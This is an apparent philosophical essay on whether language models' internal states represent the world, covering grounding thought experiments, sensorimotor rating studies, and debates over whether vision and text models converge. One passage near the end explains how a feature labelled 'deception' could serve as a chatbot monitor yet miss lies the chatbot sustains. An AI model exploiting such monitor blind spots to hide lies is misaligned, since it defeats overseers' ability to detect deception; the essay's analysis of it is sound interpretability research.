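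The researchers also forced the Assistant to choose an option it had previously rejected, such as lower food prices over animal welfare or the reverse. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, more strongly than after factual errors or choices that were wrong for some other person. This could be a state about the Assistant's own preferences, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose. Without an intervention on "BUT", we can't tell whether the state has more than observer-relative content.

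The most striking candidate for a state about the model's own activity appears when a model is told not to think about something. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the J-space. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

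The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The forbidden concept surfaced on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with. People who write about trying not to think of a white bear report the same result, and a model could have learned from such texts that the attempt fails and people get annoyed. If so, "damn" would reflect general knowledge about people, or a reaction suited to the Assistant. Researchers could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the J-space while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" disappeared too, the state would depend on what the model had been representing.

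## What do sensing and acting give an organism that text does not give a model?

When a frog snaps at a fly, the fly is in front of it, and the frog gets a meal if it catches it. A text-trained model has only what people have written about flies, and many people think this prevents its states from being about flies at all. But sensing and acting give an animal several things, and some AI systems now have some of these without the others.

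### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

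The octopus handles small talk well, because it only has to sound like B. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail, because a useful answer has to connect words with real things.

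This has held up poorly as a prediction about what text-trained systems can say. When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults. In their retelling of the story, the castaways might never notice the octopus.

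Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, however good they are. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus receives only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions would reveal which intentions go with them. Their argument is about understanding, but Williams notes that the story raises a similar problem for internal representations.

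The octopus story gives a good reason to doubt that text alone would let a system identify the things it talks about. It is weaker evidence about content, because the octopus is indirectly connected to coconuts through what A and B write, and most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect. We also can't tell from it whether seeing, touching or using things is what matters, because the octopus has done none of these with anything on the islands.

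### A model trained on other people's lives

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with a thought experiment about a network that has much of what the octopus lacks. Engineers invent a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth. The engineers then train a network on the recordings, much as they would train a language model. The network receives part of someone's life in short chunks, perhaps five seconds each, and predicts the next chunk. After training, it can continue any recording with sights, sounds and movements that nobody could distinguish from a real person's.

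This network would have sensorimotor grounding, meaning its representations of words would be closely tied to representations of sensations and movements. Its representation of "football" would be tied to the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the motor commands for kicking. *Language writ large* (2025) holds that this grounding lets people connect words with things in the world, and that language models completely lack it. The paper suggests that constraints inherent in human language may instead explain some of the coherence of the models' output.

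But the network trained on recordings has never touched a football. Like a language model, it has only data that people produced through their own contact with the world. It is trained only to predict the next item. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that even complete sensorimotor grounding wouldn't guarantee referential grounding.

They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and that a network trained on them might well speak more convincingly than a language model, but they regard this as a difference of degree. The thought experiment therefore makes a good case that rich sensory data aren't enough for content. It can't show that acting makes no difference, because the network only predicts other people's actions and is never trained on what its own actions would have led to.

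### Four things that usually come together

An animal's contact with the world differs from a text-trained model's in at least four ways.

Present causal contact means that the thing a state is about is affecting the state now. The frog's signal can mean that there is food here now because light from the fly is reaching the frog's eyes. A text-trained model can have general information about flies, but it can't detect a particular fly unless something in its prompt depends on that fly.

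Sensory format is the form in which information arrives. A photograph of a face contains details that a description would leave out, and a network can use some of them even if no one has a word for them.

An animal can affect what it finds out next, for example by turning its head, walking round an obstacle or biting into a fruit.

Correction by results means that the outcome of an animal's own act changes how it acts later. A rat that gets a shock when it presses a lever will probably stop pressing it. Preference training also corrects a model's own answers, but it uses raters' opinions of them.

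Any of these can occur without some of the others.

| System | Present contact | Sensory format | Control over sampling | Lasting correction by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with only pre-training | No | No | No | No |
| Network trained on sensorigraph recordings | No | Yes | No | No |
| Language model that receives live thermometer readings as text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Language model that uses tools, with fixed weights | Often | No | Yes | No |
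| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermometer readings show that present contact doesn't require anything like an eye or an ear. If a model receives the text "Oslo, 4 °C" because it is 4 °C in Oslo at that moment, the temperature affects the model's activations about as directly as it affects someone reading the same figure on a screen.

### Why it helps to choose the test

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important things an organism gains from sensing and acting are control over what it senses and the chance to correct its model of the world. They describe brains as generative models that predict the sensations an organism's interactions with the world will produce. Generative AI also learns to predict, but they call its models passive. An organism has to act to stay alive, so its model has to predict and control what it will sense as a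 result of its own movements. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that organisms can therefore constantly test their best models by intervening in the world, and that this testing is essential for developing genuine understanding.

An invented example shows what intervening can add to a record of what others did. Suppose the ice on a lake is thick enough to walk on for half the days of winter. The villagers check it first. They cross on every safe day, and by mistake on 4% of the unsafe ones. A network learns from a list of crossings that doesn't mention the checks. In this list, the proportion of crossings that ended safely is

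0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.5 / 0.52 ≈ 0.96.

A robot that relied on this figure and crossed on random days would fall in on half its attempts. More lists of the same kind would only reinforce the network's estimate of 0.96, but a few crossings of its own would expose the mistake.

Choosing where to look also saves effort. Suppose the ice is thick near the shore and becomes too thin at some unknown point within 128 metres. Someone who drills a hole halfway out, and then keeps drilling at the middle of whichever stretch must contain that point, can narrow it down to one metre with seven holes, because 2⁷ = 128. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere, drilling n holes at random places narrows it down to a stretch of 2 × 128/(n + 2) metres on average. Seven random holes therefore leave about 28 metres on average, and it takes 254 to reduce the average to one metre.

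This may be partly why language models need so much text. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, and suggest that interactive experience might reduce the amount needed.

However, other people's tests can be as useful as our own if they recorded the right things. Adding the villagers' checks to the list would have corrected the figure of 0.96, and any reader could work out where the edge is from a record of the seven well-placed holes. Text contains many reports of other people's experiments, along with advice such as "never cross before testing the ice". But an animal that can act can test whatever it is uncertain about at that moment, including things that nobody has written down. This supports the claim that intervention makes models of the world more accurate, but it would take a further argument to show that understanding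 is impossible without it.

### What changes when a model uses tools

Many language models can now search the web, run programs and operate a computer, and they receive the results as input. "Passive" no longer describes such a model well, because its output partly determines what input it receives next.

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. The model sees only the code, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, so they argue that it can't learn what the programs mean. But a model that can run code can get the missing inputs and outputs. If it writes a sorting function that crashes on an empty list, it can run the function on one and read the error message.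 It can also choose the input that would best distinguish between two explanations of a fault, much as the person on the ice chooses where to drill.

Only some tools provide this kind of test. Running a program or reading a sensor does, because the result depends on the computer or the temperature rather than on anyone's opinion of it. A web search usually returns more of what people have written, so the model has only chosen which testimony to read.

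The result of an action also has to change the system that acted. If the model's weights stay fixed, an error message can change what the model does for the rest of the task, but it doesn't affect the next task unless the system stores a note about it. Developers can make results have a lasting effect by rewarding the model during training when its actions succeed, as they do with code that passes tests. The results then help determine which internal states training keeps.

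Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning module, or the whole loop over time. Suppose a separate program detects each crash and sends the model a message to try again. The loop corrects errors, but the model may have no state that tracks whether its last attempt worked. Researchers could check this by removing the message and seeing whether the model still changes its approach after a crash.

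Tool use therefore answers part of the argument in *Generating meaning*, because models that use tools can intervene and get results, at least in the environments people have connected them to. They still don't have to act to stay alive, and whether content or understanding depends on that is a separate question.

### Comparing human and model ratings

Researchers have also tried to measure what text leaves out. The rationale, given in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), is that if representations learned with and without grounding don't differ measurably, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters to the questions being asked.

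*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions were not directly about sensing or moving, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Xu and colleagues gave four models instructions similar to those the human participants had received, and ran each model four times. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

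The models' average ratings had a rank correlation above 0.50 with people's on most of the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. The correlations were significantly weaker on the sensory and motor dimensions, and this pattern remained after adjusting for how concrete the words were.

Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed less with a person than two people did with each other.

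| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They then used the ratings to calculate how similar words were to one another, and compared the models' results with people's. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when we also consider taste and appearance. The OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), but much less well on the motor dimensions (1.87). The Google models matched people much less well on both the sensory and motor dimensions, with no significant difference between the two. So the finding that models do worst on movement depends partly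 on which models are tested and how. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about what they see and hear, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

Learning from images seemed to help most on the dimensions that people's ratings tied most closely to vision. Across the 18 dimensions, closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM. But the models in each pair probably differed in other ways too, and the companies haven't published enough detail to separate the effects. The results for taste suggest that images weren't the only cause. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by 2.79 standard deviations, and for GPT-4 the gap was only 0.05, even though taste is almost unrelated to vision in people's ratings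 and GPT-4 can't taste.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' sensorimotor ratings by training the models further on some of the human ratings. The models hadn't gained any new sensory experience, so part of their earlier difficulty may have been turning what they had learned from text into numbers on a scale. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains, since the more it contains, the harder it is to separate what comes from language from what comes from the senses.

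### Rating a concept and saying what comes to mind

Newer models do well when researchers ask them directly to rate words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average. The estimated ceiling, the correlation between two groups of people, was about 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

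The results were very different when Chlapanis and colleagues gave models an abstract word and asked what came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers for 293 words into four categories: sensation and movement, internal states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. They checked whether models used each category for the same words as people did. No model's average correlation exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best result was about 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91.

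Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer answers about emotions and internal states. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people did, but often for different words.

The ceilings compare averages over groups of people, so a single person would probably fall short of them too. But random variation in the models' answers can't explain the whole gap, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people. Another language model sorted the answers, which could have biased the results, but when people re-sorted those of the three leading models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

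Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in Google's Gemma models that track some of these dimensions. Strengthening one of these features made the model give more answers of the matching kind. The models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but, unless asked for it, use it differently from people.

None of these studies directly tests what a model's internal states are about. Xu and colleagues asked models how exciting "human beings think each word is", which is a question about people. How much people experience flowers by smelling them is also a fact about people. A model can learn it from text without smelling anything, just as someone who has lost their sense of smell can know it. An inaccurate rating is evidence that text leaves out some information or makes it hard to extract, but it doesn't show that the states a model forms when it reads about flowers aren't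 about flowers.

### Colour without sight

Much of what people know about colours concerns how they relate to each other and to objects, even though colour seems like something we have to see to know about. Text carries some of this relational knowledge, which may be why Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between text-trained models' activations for colour words and how those colours look to people. According to Williams, the match was statistically significant on two methods of analysis.

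People blind from birth also learn about colours largely from language. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Some researchers have compared this knowledge with that of language models and suggest that language can substitute for a body in a model.

The comparison with blind people gives good evidence that content doesn't require the usual sensory format. A blind person who says that ripe tomatoes are red is making a true statement about the colour of tomatoes. But blindness removes only one sense. A blind person can hold a tomato, ask a friend what colour it is, and be wrong about whether it is ripe. Xu and colleagues point out that blind people still have touch and internal sensations, which are correlated with visual knowledge. A text-trained model lacks all of these, so its case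 is more extreme, and blind people's success in talking about colour doesn't guarantee the model's.

Relations between colours can't determine on their own which colour is which. If we space six colours evenly around a circle (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet), we can turn the circle to any of six positions and also flip it over, so there are twelve ways to assign the names that keep the same neighbours. Real colour space is less symmetrical, which rules out some of these. Adding "tomatoes are red" would help fix the names, but only if the word "tomatoes" is already connected to tomatoes. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about meaning in general. Many networks of representations could be equally coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why ours fits this world. A blind person could connect the word to tomatoes by handling them and talking to people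 who can see them. For a text-trained model, the connection would have to come through what people have written about tomatoes and through training that rewarded accurate answers.

### Adding a camera or a robot body

CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with captions. One part of it turns an image into a vector v, and another turns each caption into a vector t. In a batch of N pairs, the loss for an image whose own caption has the vector t₁ is

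−log [exp(v·t₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ/τ)],

where the sum covers all N captions and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the image's vector gets closer to its own caption than to the others. CLIP also learns in the other direction, from captions to images.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, which gives it some sensorimotor grounding. But if a photograph shows a wax apple and its caption says "apple", matching the two counts as a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this training to give CLIP's states functions that concern the world, and conclude that adding images doesn't by itself solve the grounding problem.

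They may be too strict about CLIP. People usually write captions by looking at what a picture shows, so a state that tracks real apples will help CLIP match most captions to the right pictures. If raters can pass on a standard of accuracy to a language model, caption writers can arguably pass one on to CLIP. This doesn't weaken their general point, because the standard would come from how people captioned the pictures, not from the pixels.

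In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, such as finding an apple and picking it up, while other parts of the system control the robot. The language model's training didn't depend on whether the robot succeeded, so its weights would stay the same even if the robot dropped every apple. The model also outputs goals for the robot to achieve, rather than statements whose truth depends on how the world already is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot body doesn't help give the language model's states content about apples.

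Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues. An agent explored a virtual room, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object, it was told the object's name, as in "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved the objects around, told the agent to "pick up a dax", and rewarded it only if it picked up the right one. Training therefore favoured states that connected the word with the object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that these states referred to objects in that virtual world. The agent had no physical body, but its own success or failure determined what it learned.

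Vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, bring this approach to physical robots. Developers train a single network on images, text, the robot's joint positions, and sequences of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps at least some internal states in these models because those states help the robot choose actions that achieve a particular result.

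How well this argument works depends on where the movements come from. If a person guided the robot through each task and the network learns to copy the movements, the network resembles the one trained on sensorigraph recordings. The data record how someone else succeeded, and the loss measures how closely the network copies that person's movements. If the network makes a mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After a mistake, the robot may be in a position that the person never got into, so the data don't include a way to recover from it. If developers instead let the robot try the task and strengthen whatever led to success, it can also learn from its own mistakes.

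The content that such training could support also depends on what counts as success. A full milk carton can look just like an empty one, but a robot that grips the full one too lightly will drop it. If training rewards successful lifts, it can select a state because that state carries information about weight, even if no caption or instruction mentioned weight. If the same robot were rewarded whenever a camera detected an apple in a bowl, a wax apple would earn the reward too, so the training would not favor states that distinguish wax apples from real ones.

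## Do different systems come to represent the same world?

Researchers have repeatedly found that networks with different training arrange the same items in similar ways, and they disagree about why. If content depends on a system's task and inputs, however, systems with different tasks and inputs should represent different things. For example, training a robot to lift milk cartons can select for a state that tracks weight, while training a network to match photographs with captions probably won't.

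*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same things, and larger models trained on more tasks come closer to representing the things themselves.

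In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) think instead that similarity between representations reflects overlap in the constraints under which systems develop. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and objective. The term "Umwelt" comes from Uexküll.

The two hypotheses differ most in what they imply about the remaining differences between networks. If Huh and colleagues are right, these should shrink as the networks become more capable. Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis implies instead that they will persist wherever the constraints differ, and that they may be just as useful to each system as the similarities are.

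### Why pictures and text might lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different systems' representations to converge. The more tasks a system is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Training also tends to find simple solutions, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

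They also prove a result about an idealised world, using a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose a valley has lightning on 5% of days, hail on 4%, and both on 2%. If they were independent, they would coincide on 0.2% of days, so their PMI is log(0.02/0.002) = log 10, or about 2.3. One villager photographs the weather and another keeps a diary. If each kind of event has its own kind of photograph and its own word, the photographs and the words coincide as often as the events do, and both records give a PMI of about 2.3.

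Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best solution gives each pair a similarity equal to its pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. A network trained on the photographs and another trained on the diary would then represent the weather with the same pattern of similarities.

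The proof depends on the one-to-one match. If the diarist writes "ice" for both hail and frost, no one can recover the figure for hail from the diary. Huh and colleagues accept that real data lack this match. For example, a description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become.

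*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Huh and colleagues could reply that the networks' representations converge towards each other because each comes to reflect the same statistics.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and nothing makes the tenth number in one correspond to the tenth in the other. Instead, they compare which items each network places close together. For each of n items, they find its k nearest neighbours in network A and its k nearest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

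(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with cars. A small version of its example uses four captioned photographs of a Fiat from the side, a Volvo from the front, a plate of fried rice and a plate of spaghetti. A vision model processes the photographs and a language model processes the captions. With k = 1, both models match each car with the other car and each dish with the other dish, because the set contains nothing closer, so the score is 1.

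Now we add a Fiat seen from the front and a Volvo seen from the side. The vision model groups the cars by pose, while the language model groups them by make.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat, side | Volvo, side | Fiat, front | 0 |
| Fiat, front | Volvo, front | Fiat, side | 0 |
| Volvo, side | Fiat, side | Volvo, front | 0 |
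| Volvo, front | Fiat, front | Volvo, side | 0 |
| Fried rice | Spaghetti | Spaghetti | 1 |
| Spaghetti | Fried rice | Fried rice | 1 |

The score has dropped to 2/6, or about 0.33, though neither model has changed. If we counted three neighbours for each car instead of one, the models would agree perfectly about the cars again, since both keep all four cars together. A score therefore means little unless we know how many items there were and how many neighbours the researchers counted.

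### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wider range of image tasks had representations more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, counting ten neighbours for each. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, or 1.6 of the ten neighbours on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the ten, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

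Other evidence doesn't depend on counting neighbours. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system could describe images and answer questions about them. Huh and colleagues also arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately by language models' vectors for colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched human colour perception. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence in networks that learn to predict an environment, though the networks' architecture limited how far they converged.

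### Asking a text model to "see"

A text-trained model's similarity to a vision model also depends on what the text-trained model is writing. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 language models trained only on text and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They averaged the models' activations during writing and compared these averages with the vectors of a network trained only on images and another trained only on sounds.

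Asking the largest model to "see" made its representations more similar to the image network's and less similar to the sound network's, and asking it to "hear" did the opposite. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to "see" the dish, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

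The effect came from the text the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues used activations from before the model had written anything, the cue reduced the similarity. Rewriting the generated text without sensory words also reduced the similarity, as did adding ten random visual words to each caption, so the details had to suit the scene. The model sometimes generated details that didn't fit. For example, when asked to "see" a map of a place on Mars called Suess, it started writing about Dr. Seuss, and its representation became less similar to the image network's.

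This is good evidence that text-trained models have learned a lot about how things look. In a test where a model answered questions about images from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. But "seeing" here means writing a longer, more visual description, and Huh and colleagues had already found that longer captions increase similarity. The prompt gives the model no new information about the particular plate of rice, and the model can't tell if it adds shrimp that aren't in the photograph.

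### Do the measures exaggerate the similarity?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the trend in the original study depended on counting neighbours. Huh and colleagues had also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and saw only a very weak trend. They preferred to count neighbours because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

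*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can inflate these scores. Even two unrelated networks get a CKA score above zero, and the score rises as their vectors get longer relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

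To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images and recalculated the best match. They set the new zero at a level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, but the correlation fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models also agreed on which items were close without agreeing on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other. *What Converges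 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the neighbour counts and the global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the shared neighbours show detailed agreement. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, so two models may agree only because nothing closer is available, as with our first four photographs. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score for a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so size alone can't explain the drop. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items, however many there were, the agreement between text and vision stayed about the same.

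Missing detail in the captions could explain this result, since a language model can't group cars by pose if the captions don't mention it. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With these longer captions, text and vision models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity. When the researchers ranked only images of the same category, the figure rose to 77–85%. This is somewhat at odds with the summary that the models share broad categories and differ on the details, but it supports the claim that a substantial gap remains.

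The trend has also weakened over time. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve at reasoning and general knowledge. The trend partly continued when ability was measured with tests closer to predicting text. These results count against full convergence between text and vision models, but not against the weaker idea that shared information limits how similar the models can become. Koepke and colleagues describe their findings as overlapping Umwelten, which is close to what Bosch and colleagues would expect.

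### Are the differences only noise?

Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between systems follow patterns that incomplete convergence can't explain. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while humans have three. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers but can't see red, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. People also differ from one another. Some are colour-blind, and extensive experience with reading or Pokémon can produce new specialised regions in the visual brain. Many vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape.

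Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks and receive enough information, and they expect specialised systems to take shortcuts. The animal examples therefore refute only the broader claim that every successful system represents the world in the same way. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't have human representations, which seems likely but is only a prediction.

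Some of Bosch and colleagues' evidence about networks favours the Platonic hypothesis. They mention that networks differ when they start training from different random weights. If two networks share an architecture, data and objective, their differences can't be adaptations to different constraints. These differences look more like the accidental variation that the hypothesis allows for.

Their argument about sampling is much better. Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from text people wrote or photographs people took, often with categories people named, and many have architectures partly inspired by the brain. They could be similar because they all learned from the human world, even if there is no single best way to represent reality. More comparisons of the same kind can't settle this. Researchers would need to train networks on very different material, such as echoes or smells,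 and see whether these too become more similar to existing models as they get larger.

Such experiments are needed to test the Umwelt hypothesis as much as its rival. With enough constraints to choose from, someone can always attribute a similarity between systems to a constraint they share and a difference to one they don't. Bosch and colleagues propose to map which constraints lead to which clusters of similar systems, and the hypothesis will be easier to test once it predicts those clusters in advance.

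### Similar arrangements can have different contents

Suppose a thermometer records a town's temperature each winter day, and a meter records how much electricity the town uses for heating. Days with similar temperatures have similar electricity use, so the days most similar to any given day are almost the same in both records. But one record is about temperature and the other is about electricity, so one can be wrong when the other is right. If the sun shines directly on the thermometer, it will read higher than the air temperature, while the meter may still be accurate.

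Two systems can get a high alignment score even if neither is accurate. Two networks that both group whales with fish score higher than a pair in which only one makes this mistake. Landau and Keren make the same point with Fodor's disjunction problem. If two models respond to horses in bad light as they do to dogs, they are perfectly aligned on these cases, but we can't tell from this whether both are mistaken.

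Systems can also represent the same thing with different arrangements. Two stations on different railway lines may be close together on a street map but far apart on a diagram of the network. Both can correctly represent which station comes next on each line. Bosch and colleagues note that an animal can detect a solid obstacle through echoes, sight or whiskers, though the signals have little in common.

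In the comparisons between text and vision, the researchers also decide what counts as the same item. For example, they pair a photograph of fried rice with its caption and compare the neighbours of each. Neither network needs access to this pairing, and the score doesn't measure whether either network's later layers use the distances the researchers calculate.

Alignment is still useful evidence. If colours fall in the same order in a network trained on text and in statistics from photographs, that order is unlikely to be an accident of one method. Huh and colleagues go further and relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful science gets closer to the truth. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence also fits a weaker conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Comparing how models use these structures in particular tasks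 would come much closer to comparing content.

### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that what a model represents might not match any human concept, because training selects its internal states for prediction, reward or control under conditions unlike those that shaped human thought. A model might therefore track real features of the world without dividing them up as we do, even though people wrote its training text.

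Agreement between models wouldn't rule out concepts that people lack, since several models could share one. Some unfamiliar concepts can be easy to explain, such as "the number of characters left on the line minus the length of the next word". Others might take pages of conditions and exceptions to describe, and some might have no description that a person could use.

This matters for the names researchers give to features. Suppose they find a direction that is active on texts about swindlers, forgers and spies, and call it "the deception feature". It might represent that someone is trying to create a false belief, or that a later passage will contradict what someone has just said. Training to predict text could favour either. Stories about swindlers usually expose them, so both descriptions fit the texts that suggested the label.

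| Text | Is someone lying? | Will later text contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler's sales pitch in a novel that exposes him | Yes | Yes |
| A witness gets a date wrong and then corrects it | No | Yes |
| A lie that nobody ever discovers | Yes | No |

If 95% of the lies in a test set are exposed later in the text, a feature that detects upcoming contradictions could catch 95% of the lies and still miss every lie that is never exposed. An engineer who used it to monitor a chatbot would get false alarms from honest corrections and no warning of a lie that the chatbot kept up. Weakening the feature might make the chatbot write fewer corrections and confessions without making it lie less.

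Even "a later passage will contradict this" describes the feature in our terms, and what the feature actually represents may fit neither column. Researchers can test a label on cases like the last two rows, where the candidate descriptions disagree, and check whether changing the feature has the effects they would expect if the label were right. If "deception" fails these tests and no other familiar word does better, they can still record what activates the feature and what it changes, but they should stop calling it the deception feature.

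## Can anything be good or bad for the system itself?

Some philosophers and biologists think a state can be right or wrong for a system only if something is at stake for that system, usually its own continued existence. A rat that misjudges a gap may fall and die, but when a language model misjudges where a line of text should end, it produces an ugly line and its weights don't change. They think this difference decides whether a system's internal states can be about anything for that system. Kevin Mitchell's essay in The Transmitter has a milder version of the idea, since it limits an animal's Umwelt to things the animal cares about.

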